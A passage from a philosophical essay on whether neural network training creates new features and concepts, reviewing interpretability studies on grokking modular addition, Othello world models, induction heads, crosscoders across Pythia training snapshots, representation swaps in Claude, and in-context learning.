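Given the readable features in random transformers, a convincing case that training created a feature would have to pass three tests:

- Absence: the method that reads the feature from the trained network can't read it from the untrained one, beyond what the input already gives away.
- Timing: the feature appears during an identifiable stretch of training.
- Use: changing the feature changes the network's behavior in the way one would expect from what the feature supposedly stands for.

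The absence test is informative only if researchers use the same probe on the trained and untrained networks. An untrained network often preserves most of its input, so a powerful enough probe could recover almost any property of the input from it. The use test guards against counting features that the researchers' tools can detect but the network doesn't use.

### Addition on a circle

The most thoroughly understood case is a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so sums wrap around to zero at 113, as hours do at 12, and 50 + 80 gives 17. Each number from 0 to 112 has its own input unit, so the input contains no information about the numbers' size or order. The network turns each number into an embedding of 128 values, combines the two embeddings by attention,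 passes the result through 512 hidden units, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Training used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network came to use a method based on trigonometry. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it places each number a on a circle at an angle of 360 × k × a/113 degrees. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, and full turns drop out just as multiples of 113 do. With k = 14, the number 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 sits at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° after subtracting a full turn, the same angle as 17.

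The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it needs two identities to add the angles A and B:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Here cos A is 0.34, sin A is 0.94, cos B is 0.85 and sin B is −0.53. The identities give 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38.2°. For each possible answer, at angle C, the output layer then computes

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

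This score equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other. A single frequency doesn't separate the answers well, because 25 is at 35.0° and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores 1.40.

Nanda and colleagues found this method by taking Fourier transforms, which break a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embeddings, and later layers used five of them. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five, described the weights from the hidden layer to the output almost perfectly. The functions cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variation along the hidden-layer directions that those weights use.

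Such matches could appear even if the network worked in some other way, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on it. The waves clearly passed this test of use. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70 percent. Removing the ten directions from the hidden layer's activity raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

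### Memorizing first

The network doesn't start out with this method. Nanda and colleagues divide its training into three stages, measured in epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

| Stage | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | The network gets the training pairs right without the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | It comes to rely on the five frequencies but still fails on new pairs |
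| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorized answers fade and accuracy on new pairs jumps to nearly 100 percent |

Researchers call the late jump grokking. To study what preceded it, Nanda and colleagues calculated two extra losses throughout training. One measures how well the network does when its output keeps only the five frequencies, and it began to fall long before the jump. The other measures its performance on the training pairs without those frequencies. This loss rose during circuit formation while the ordinary training loss stayed flat, so the network was replacing one way of getting the same answers with another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized answers, which masks the general method until that method is strong enough.

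Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, seems to be why a network changes its method even after it gets every training answer right. The circular method gets the same answers with smaller weights, and the networks never switched to it without weight decay or something similar. A nativist can point out that a built-in preference therefore helped to produce the waves. But weight decay favors small weights whatever the task is, so it is the kind of general mechanism that empiricists accept.

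The absence test gives a mixed result. The untrained embeddings are 113 random lists of 128 values, which are almost certainly linearly independent. A linear probe could therefore recover cos A from them at any of the 56 frequencies, simply because every number has its own input unit. Training strengthened a few of these waves and the rest faded, which fits the view that training selects among existing features.

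For waves in the *sum*, such as cos(A + B), however, a linear probe on the untrained layer could recover less than a tenth of the variation on average, by a rough count. The probe has at most 512 independent patterns to combine, one for each hidden unit, and there are thousands of independent ways for a pattern to depend on a pair of numbers. Random weights treat all the numbers alike, so they don't favor cos(A + B) over other patterns of the same general kind. After training, a single direction in the layer captures over 90 percent of the variation in cos(A + B).

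### Are the waves primitive?

The identity for cos(A + B) makes it look like a complex feature built from cos A, cos B, sin A and sin B. But cos A isn't complex just because it is a weighted sum of 113 input units, though a nativist might say this means it is built from the inputs. As with "green or triangular", being definable from the inputs doesn't make a feature complex.

For cos(A + B), there is direct evidence that the output layer does not need the parts. Nanda and colleagues found 433 hidden units whose activity mostly followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. They then kept only the terms in each unit's formula that correspond to cos(A + B) and sin(A + B), and discarded whatever else the unit carried about A and B separately. The loss fell by 77 percent. The wave in the sum is therefore primitive for the output layer, although the computation that produces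 it has plenty of structure.

The network's representation of an answer is a better candidate for a complex concept. Ten values together identify the answer 17, and the output layer uses each of them. As in the family-tree network, training seems to have produced both new basic features and new combinations.

The method isn't limited to transformers, since *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a recurrent network, which takes its inputs one at a time. Still, addition modulo 113 is a tiny, artificial task with an exact solution. Even if a wave at frequency 14 is a new and primitive feature, it is very different from the concept DOG.

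### A game board and a copying mechanism

A slightly earlier study applied the absence test directly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The network's only inputs were the names of the squares where players had put their discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

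In Othello, a move flips the opponent's discs that it traps, so a disc's color depends on the moves made since it was placed. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the error rate at the best layer of each network.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
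| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time, so the random network did contain some information about the board. That information was already in the input, because the list of moves shows which squares have discs on them. Training added information about the discs' colors. The linear probes alone would have suggested that training added very little, so the result of an absence test depends heavily on the choice of probe. Li and colleagues took the board representation to be essentially nonlinear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations in the same trained network.

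The network's board representation also passes the use test. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered board. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These comparisons don't show when the board representation formed, because they involve only the untrained and the finished network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that all of them recovered the layout of the board.

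The classic evidence about when features form during training comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). An attention head is one of several parallel parts of an attention layer, each of which brings in information from particular earlier tokens. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head can then find where the current token last occurred and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", this pair of heads makes "Dalloway" more likely to come next.

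Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short period early on, while the model suddenly got much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The change was abrupt enough to leave a visible bump in the loss curve. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement moved with them. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence that the heads produce the ability is mostly correlational.

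Good evidence shows when induction heads form and, in small models, that the model uses them. They are weaker evidence about concepts, because an induction head does the same thing with any two tokens and works as readily on random sequences as on names. It is better described as a procedure than as a representation of anything in particular.

### Following features across snapshots

Researchers are now trying to follow thousands of features at once through the training of real language models. Developers of some open models publish snapshots, copies of the weights saved at various training steps. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features for all the snapshots. If a separate sparse autoencoder were trained on each snapshot instead, feature 500 in one dictionary would be unrelated to feature 500 in the next.

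Let aₜ(x) be the activity of a layer at snapshot t when the model processes token x. The crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths from all the snapshots together, and then reconstructs the activity at each snapshot separately:

f(x) = g(ΣEₜaₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + dₜ

The function g sets weak values to zero. Each feature i has one strength fᵢ(x) for a given token, but it has a different direction Dₜ,ᵢ at each snapshot. In the simplest version, training minimizes

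Σ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + ΣΣfᵢ(x)‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over snapshots. The second is a penalty on every feature in use, proportional to the feature's strength times the length of its direction. For example, if a feature has strength 2 on some token and its direction has length 0, 0.5 and 1.5 at three successive snapshots, it adds 0, 1 and 3 to the penalty. If the feature doesn't help reconstruct the first snapshot, the crosscoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking the direction's length there to nearly zero. Researchers therefore use this length to measure how strongly the feature is present at each snapshot.

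Ge, Shu and colleagues applied this method to two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). They analyzed a middle layer of each model across 32 snapshots, from step 0 to step 143,000, using a dictionary of up to 98,304 features. Most features fell into two groups. Initialization features were present at step 0, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Emergent features began to form mainly around step 1,000, 0.7 percent of the way through training, and most then lasted for more than 60 percent of the snapshots.

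Some kinds of feature tended to appear before others. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that respond to a repeated pattern, as induction heads do, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent features. The more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31). In the first two layers of the small model, most features were present from initialization. Many features in early layers respond to single tokens, as do features in random transformers.

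Most features changed direction so much around step 1,000 that their new directions were nearly at right angles to their old ones. After that they turned only slowly. Unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly always close to a right angle, so this is evidence that the features were absent beforehand.

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues found that the model first goes through a statistical phase, in which it learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which, and then a feature-learning phase. These phases partly resemble the two stages in Fodor's account of how people acquire DOORKNOB. But the same update rule operates throughout, as with NETtalk, and the early statistics are about pairs of tokens, whereas Fodor's stereotypes are about the things the later concepts apply to.

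### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, focused on the use test. They asked which features help a model make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys are". To measure a feature's effect at a snapshot, they estimated how far the model would shift from the right verb toward the wrong one if the feature's strength were set to zero. They then divided the absolute value of each effect by the sum of the feature's absolute effects across the snapshots being compared.

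In Pythia's one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on such sentences rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so this is roughly between steps 64 and 2,000, which includes the point where Ge and colleagues saw most features begin. Here are some of the features that mattered:

| What the feature responds to | Share of effect at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
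|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model seems to start with detectors for particular words and word endings and later rely more on grammatical categories. New features kept appearing after accuracy had leveled off. In BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, Bayazit and colleagues found early features that responded in only one language, such as a detector for main verbs in English. More of the later features worked across several languages.

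A feature for plural nouns is a much better candidate for being new than a feature for "-ans", since no single token supplies it. But the table doesn't settle the absence test. It gives each feature's share of its own total effect, so a small early share doesn't show that the feature was missing. None of these snapshots is from step 0, either. Bayazit and colleagues also acknowledge that their slope-based estimates don't strictly guarantee a causal effect.

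### Present before it matters

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) pointed out a problem with dating features by their effects on behavior. In its last step, a language model uses a set of weights called the readout to convert the final layer's activity into a score for every token. These weights also start at random values, so a model might contain the right information before its readout can convert it into the right scores.

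The test used prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a linear probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512. The model's own predictions were still at chance, even when its readout was replaced with one from any other intermediate snapshot. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone stayed near chance. In a wider set of tests, the same gap between probe and predictions appeared in every agreement task where the probe had started near chance before training.

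The use test can therefore give a later date than the absence test. The relevant date depends on what it takes to represent something. On Shea's theory, the model carried information about number at step 512 but didn't yet represent it, at least for the purpose of choosing verbs. A nativist who follows Rey could say that the model possessed PLURAL for a while before making it manifest. Rey's distinction would be more substantial here than usual, because a probe can detect the difference. But it wouldn't help the case for innateness, because training produced the information as well as the model's use of it.

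To see what controls the timing, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout developed earlier and closed the gap sooner, with almost no effect on the final loss. So when an ability appears in behavior can depend on a setting that has little to do with when the underlying feature forms.

### Whether the dictionary creates the features

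The main worry is that a crosscoder has to describe the model's activity as a set of sparse features, whether or not the model is organized that way. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how networks forget, treats the dictionary only as an approximation of the features a network has learned. The shared list of strengths is a particular concern for claims about novelty. A crosscoder combines all the snapshots to determine when a feature is active. If a feature responds to one set of tokens early in training and a different set later, the crosscoder has to represent it as two features, one that fades and one that emerges, even if the change was smooth.

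The choice of snapshots also matters. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and classified 24 percent of its features as early ones that decay. When they left out the snapshots before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02 percent. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since nobody can see an early feature decay without early snapshots, but it shows that such percentages depend on the dictionary and the choice of snapshots as much as on the model.

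Ge and colleagues offer several replies. If the crosscoder had merged unrelated features, the results should be hard to interpret, but they found them interpretable. A crosscoder could also split one feature into two, and they saw this in rare cases among very active features. In their most useful control, they trained a linear probe at each snapshot to predict from the model's activity whether a given feature was active. The probe's error rose as the feature's length fell, with an average correlation of −0.87, so the lengths track something that a simpler tool can also find. The control isn't fully independent, though, because the crosscoder supplied the probes' labels.

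Interventions are useful evidence only when they are compared with a control. Ge and colleagues could disrupt performance on their tasks by removing a few dozen features, or restore it by keeping them. But Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders were also good at editing behavior, so this kind of success doesn't show that a dictionary has found the network's own features. A study by He and colleagues included a suitable control. Using a reconstruction of the final readout, they found eight features that accounted for most of the preference for the right verb. Removing these features lowered accuracy from 90 to 49 percent, whereas accuracy was 93 percent after removing random features of similar size and frequency.

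The best protection is evidence that doesn't depend on a dictionary. He and colleagues found that the readout changed rapidly between steps 512 and about 1,600, and 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries indicated the same period. They then tested the readout weights directly with probes for 35 categories of word, such as nouns for animals. In the smallest model, the typical probe started at chance, and all 35 categories became readable by step 1,000. Their controls showed that word frequency, length and similar properties couldn't account for this. Together, the simple probes, the timing of the change and the untrained baseline are stronger evidence of new structure than any single crosscoder feature.

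### Sudden and gradual formation

Ge and colleagues found that some features reached full strength quickly, while others took much of training. However, Pythia has no snapshots between steps 512 and 1,000, so a change spread over those 488 steps would look sudden. Gradual formation can also produce a sudden change in behavior. The addition network's accuracy on new pairs jumped, but the waves behind that improvement had been growing for thousands of epochs.

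The waves grew slowly, which fits triggering less well than sudden formation would. The more general claim that training selects among fixed options is compatible with either speed, because a gradual change also passes through settings that were possible all along. But halfway through that change, the network is partly memorizing and partly using waves, so the nativist has to include a vast number of such mixtures among the options. The options are then just settings of the weights, which hardly anyone would call a stock of concepts.

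If a feature formed suddenly, those who think training creates new primitives could easily answer Stich's question about when a representation begins. Gradual formation leaves the starting point vague. A vague start doesn't make the feature any less new, just as a town can be new even if no one can name the day it stopped being a village. But it does mean, as Stich warned, that features aren't symbols of Fodor's kind.

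Speed matters less on Shea's account of learning. A blow to the head might produce a concept gradually if the swelling took a week, but that wouldn't make the process learning.

Gradual formation gives some support to the view that possession comes in degrees, but in the addition network the degree depends on what one measures. If R(c) is the number of bits needed to correct the network's answers on new pairs, the network made little progress between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, because its loss on those pairs stayed flat. If we first remove everything except the five frequencies, the same network was improving for much of that time. Rule and Piantadosi's formula allows either measurement, so anyone who uses it has to decide whether a network already possesses, to some degree, a method that its memorized answers prevent it from using.

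## Whether learned features are concepts

A nativist can accept that training gave Pythia a feature for plural nouns and still deny that the feature is a concept. A bathroom scale responds to weight, after all, and nobody thinks it has the concept WEIGHT. Four conditions come up when philosophers say what more a concept needs:

- It combines with other concepts in complete thoughts, and makes the same contribution to each.
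- It is available to reasoning in general, not just to a single task.
- It can misrepresent, so there is such a thing as applying it to the wrong object.
- It is more than a stereotype.

### Why stereotypes aren't concepts

Neural networks are good at learning statistical patterns, so a nativist will suspect that their features are only stereotypes. Fodor thought that people could learn a stereotype without learning the concept, because stereotypes don't combine the way concepts must. For example, a goldfish is a stereotypical pet fish, but it is not a stereotypical pet or a stereotypical fish.

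BROWN COW is another example. It applies to whatever BROWN and COW both apply to, so anyone with those two concepts can think about brown cows, even if they have never seen or heard of one. Suppose people consider cows placid but brown cows dangerous. Their stereotype of brown cows then includes danger, but their stereotypes of cows and of brown things don't, so they couldn't have got it by combining the two. Some concepts have no stereotype at all. For example, nothing is a typical non-cow, yet people can easily think about things that aren't cows.

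If this is right, a concept can't be a stereotype. But a system that learns from statistics might learn more than stereotypes. A feature could respond most strongly to typical cows but contribute only "cow" when it combines with other features. To find out whether features work this way, we have to look at how they combine.

One informal test favors the nativist. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, asked GPT-4o's image generator for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, and it succeeded every time. When they asked for an ape instead, it always failed, for example by adding two thumbs or leaving out a finger. A system that can combine MAN with EXTRA THUMB should also be able to combine APE with EXTRA THUMB, so perhaps a stereotype of ape hands interfered. But the paper shows only a few pictures from a model released in early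 2025, and someone who can't draw hands can still think about an ape with an extra thumb.

### Whether the reply to Fodor needs concepts

Shea thinks one can answer Fodor without settling whether learned features are concepts. He points out that a mind might have a state that is correct when there is a snake on the ground, even though no part of the state stands for the snake or the ground. Such a state represents something but has no concepts as parts. According to Shea, Fodor's reasons for nativism apply to these states just as much as to concepts. If a learner can acquire new content only by a rational transition from old content, then a new non-conceptual representation is as impossible to learn as a new concept. A network that learns such a representation is therefore a counterexample to that premise.

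That seems right about Fodor's argument, but his conclusion could still be true, because concepts might be unlearned for some reason that doesn't apply to simpler representations. To show that training produces concepts, one would have to establish that some features meet the four conditions.

### Representation in language models

The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models at least have representations. He proposes that an internal state R of a system represents a feature z of the world or of the input if:

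1. R carries information about z.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables behavior related to z that withstands small changes in circumstances.
4. R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behavior.

He claims that the four together are sufficient, but not that each is necessary. The information in the first condition is mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R)

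H(z) is the uncertainty about z in bits, and H(z|R) is the average uncertainty that remains after one learns R. Suppose the four kinds of card are equally common. In the tidy solution of the card network, h1 is on for exactly the three kinds that are flurgs (green, triangular or both), so learning whether h1 is on removes all 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a card is a flurg. But it also gives 0.31 bits of information about whether the card is green. We can't use the first condition to determine whether h1 represents being a flurg or being green, so we have to rely mostly on the other three.

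Behavior alone can't settle whether a system uses internal representations. Yetman imagines a woman, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a rule such as "take every right turn". Similarly, a language model's correct answers don't show how it produced them. Some critics think these models only look up stored responses, so Yetman turns to experiments that test this and others that intervene inside the model.

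His main example is the Othello network. Li and colleagues also trained it on games with a quarter of the game tree missing, and 99.98 percent of its top predictions on ordinary games were still legal, which a table of stored games couldn't have achieved. When later researchers switched a square from "yours" to "mine" in the network's activity, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, as they had in Li and colleagues' own interventions.

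Yetman also describes an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its original strength. The model then brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even claimed to *be* the bridge. This is weaker evidence than the Othello result, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders were about as good at editing behavior as fully trained ones. The Othello result is also stronger because the network changed its predictions as the rules of the game require, rather than just mentioning the altered square more often.

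Yetman deliberately takes no position on whether any of these representations are concepts. The Othello network performs only one task, so it gives little evidence about whether its board representation could be used for others.

### One representation, many uses

Language models do many jobs, so researchers can test availability directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that a model can put into words, then asked what else the model does with them. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

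Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activity would affect what the model goes on to write. Let h be the activity at a layer ℓ and position t, and h_final the final layer's activity at the same or a later position t′. They calculated

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

over many positions in a thousand passages of text. Multiplying a layer's activity by J estimates its usual effect on the final layer, and the model's readout then converts the result into a score for every token. Averaging over many passages matters because it picks out what the activity generally disposes the model to write, whatever the present context. Each token gets its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

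In the best test of combination, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompts about France's capital, language and continent. They replaced the model's activity along the "France" direction with the same amount along the direction for another country, such as China, and changed nothing else. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. The same replacement worked in each prompt, which suggests that a single representation contributes to several different thoughts, as a concept should.

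The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling its strength raised that to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them don't line up with the directions for number words.

The swaps also worked on intermediate steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. In 50 problems of this type, such swaps succeeded 70 percent of the time. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the "ant" direction did not change the answer simply by containing some "6".

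These results are hard to explain if the representations are only stereotypes. A stereotype of ants might include six legs, but the model also has to select that fact over the others when the question calls for it. Still, the J-space contains many loose associations. After the model read the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A person who hears "shark" might think of the ocean too, so these associations don't count against the model having SHARK, but they make it harder to say which part of the activity is the concept.

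### Availability and Fodor's 1981 suggestion

Much of what a model represents doesn't seem to be generally available. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with one of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore have another representation of the language, or another way of using it, that the swap didn't affect.

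A second experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. To continue a passage, the model had to track how many characters fit on a line. It did this well, although no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't change where it broke lines. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from F to S.

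The line count resembles Fodor's 1981 idea of a candidate concept that is at first available only to the learning mechanism. One process uses the line count, and it becomes available to others only when a task requires it.

The resemblance is imperfect, because Fodor meant a lasting change caused by evidence, whereas the count enters the J-space only for one prompt, and the weights don't change. But people keep the concept COW when they aren't thinking about cows, so the relevant question is whether a representation *can* become available. An untrained model can't answer questions about a line's length or use it to find a letter, so training must have produced that ability. If a candidate becomes a learned concept by becoming available in this way, then training can produce learned concepts, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it does so by confirming a hypothesis.

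The feature for plural nouns may fall short of this standard. Gurnee and colleagues found that "past" never appeared in the J-space when the model continued a story in the past tense, although it did appear when they asked the model about the time of the events. The plural feature could likewise make verbs agree with their subjects without being available for anything else. When they suppressed the strongest J-space activity across many layers, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero.

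The lens assigns directions only to single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. It also starts from what the model is disposed to write, so the link with verbal report is unsurprising. The results about reasoning are more informative, but even the successful swaps there left a good share of answers unchanged.

### What makes a misfire an error

Suppose a feature that usually responds to dogs also activates for a fox at dusk. This is an error if the feature means *dog*, but not if it means *dog or fox at dusk*. We can't tell which it means from a list of the inputs that activate it, because the list would include any errors too. Asymmetric dependence and infotel semantics are both attempts to determine the correct meaning, the first from how the feature's causal connections depend on one another and the second from what made training succeed.

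A study by Levinstein and Herrmann, which Yetman discusses, shows how hard the question is in practice. They trained probes on a language model's activity to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were right between 72 and 97 percent of the time on the original kinds of statement, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other property that usually goes along with truth. It could also be that the model has a representation of truth that goes wrong on negations. To decide between these explanations, one would have to know what the model itself uses the activity for.

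The swap experiments provide a clearer case. After the swap, the model's J-space activity indicated French while the passage was in Spanish, and the model gave the kind of wrong answers that a mistaken belief would produce. The activity counts as an error because later processing uses it as information about the passage's language. The researchers caused this error, but the same standard applies to natural ones. For example, even the best probe of the Othello network got a few squares wrong. Some of these errors may come from the probe, but if the network then predicted moves that would be legal only on the board the probe decoded, the error would be in the network.

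The philosopher Harding proposed that something can represent only if it can misrepresent, on the grounds that misrepresentation explains failure. Yetman rejects this condition. He replies that a map of Toronto with only the highways right will serve a driver who stays on the highways, while an accurate map is no help to someone who holds it upside down. He is right that error and failure can each occur without the other. But the first map is wrong about the side streets, so it meets Harding's condition, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. Giving up the condition would also help the nativist, who could then say that features merely correlate with things and are never right or wrong about them.

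### The same output from different insides

The strongest evidence against counting learned features as concepts is about how networks organize their representations. A network can get every answer right without any representation that makes the same contribution wherever it is needed.

The card network's other way of dividing its task illustrates this. One hidden unit detects cards that are green but not triangular, and the other detects cards that are triangular but not green. This version gives the same answers as the tidy solution, but the two fail differently if we hold the first hidden unit at zero. This version then fails only on green cards that aren't triangular, while the tidy solution fails on both kinds of card that need a "yes". *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent by observation but disagreeing under intervention.

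Kumar and colleagues compared two larger networks in this way. Each draws a picture of a skull by computing each pixel's color from its coordinates. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm randomly changed the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. To make the second, they gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture, which it did almost perfectly.

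Because the only inputs are coordinates, the activity of every hidden unit can be drawn as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted through later ones, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units' images were a patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could alter the width of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions.

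"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the second kind of organization fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate pieces do what one piece could do, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent of it. If a network's representation of counting were fractured, it would use one procedure for pencils and another for chickens, and no part of it would contribute the same thing to every thought about number. The paper gives GPT-3 as a possible example, since it added up stationery correctly and farm animals incorrectly. GPT-4 got both right, but that doesn't show whether it had one procedure or more of them than GPT-3.

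The comparison is limited partly because the trained network only had to reproduce one picture and was trained on all of it, so it never faced a new case in which representing symmetry would have helped. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls as a future experiment. The Picbreeder network also had an advantage unrelated to gradient descent. Visitors chose among random variations for many generations, which favors networks whose variations look meaningful, and the weight test measures this. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks than the originals when given a fixed picture to match. The fixed target may therefore matter more than the training method.

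They checked whether the disorder appeared only because they were looking at the wrong directions in the trained network's activity, but it remained when they looked at other directions. Gradient descent doesn't always lead to disorder, though. The addition network replaced its memorized answers with one method that works for every pair of numbers.

Their evidence from larger models is less direct. They cite work that found many narrow rules in the Othello network, such as one for updating three particular squares after a particular move. Narrow rules are a poor way to understand Othello, but they can still feed a single representation of each square. People likewise recognize dogs by sight, sound and smell without having three concepts of dogs.

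The France swap comes closer to testing for fracture inside a language model. If the model had unrelated representations of France for capitals, languages and continents, one replacement couldn't have changed all three answers. The swap's success with countries is evidence of a shared representation. It worked poorly with number words, as one would expect if the model's representations of numbers were fractured, but the lens may have missed those representations. Some learned features may therefore come much closer to being concepts than others in the same model.

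## What language models learn from a prompt with their weights fixed

Suppose someone gives a language model this prompt: "A flurg is any figure that is green or triangular. I have a green circle, a red triangle and a red square, and I throw away every flurg. What do I have left?" The right answer is the red square. To reach it, the model has to apply an invented word to figures that the definition doesn't mention, and combine that word with "every" and "throw away". Its weights don't change, so the definition has no effect on a later conversation that leaves it out. Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning.

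The best current models nearly always follow a definition given in the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that each give a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra used the new meaning on 99.8 percent of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0 percent. With the new definitions removed, both GPT models used the ordinary meanings about 98 percent of the time, so the definitions in the prompt caused the change.

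A nativist would say that the model has merely learned a label, because it already had GREEN, OR and TRIANGULAR, and the definition specified which combination of them "flurg" stands for. An opponent could reply that the model can now use "flurg" correctly in sentences it has never seen, which it couldn't do before the prompt defined the word.

The nativist seems to be right about this prompt. FLURG, like LIFT in Rule and Piantadosi's example, adds nothing to what its parts could already express. The weights also don't change, so whatever the model uses to represent things was in place before the prompt. In-context learning is therefore the best case for the view that a learner only selects among options fixed in advance.

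### Inferring a latent concept

Many prompts give examples instead of a definition. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish", although the prompt contains no instruction to give nationalities.

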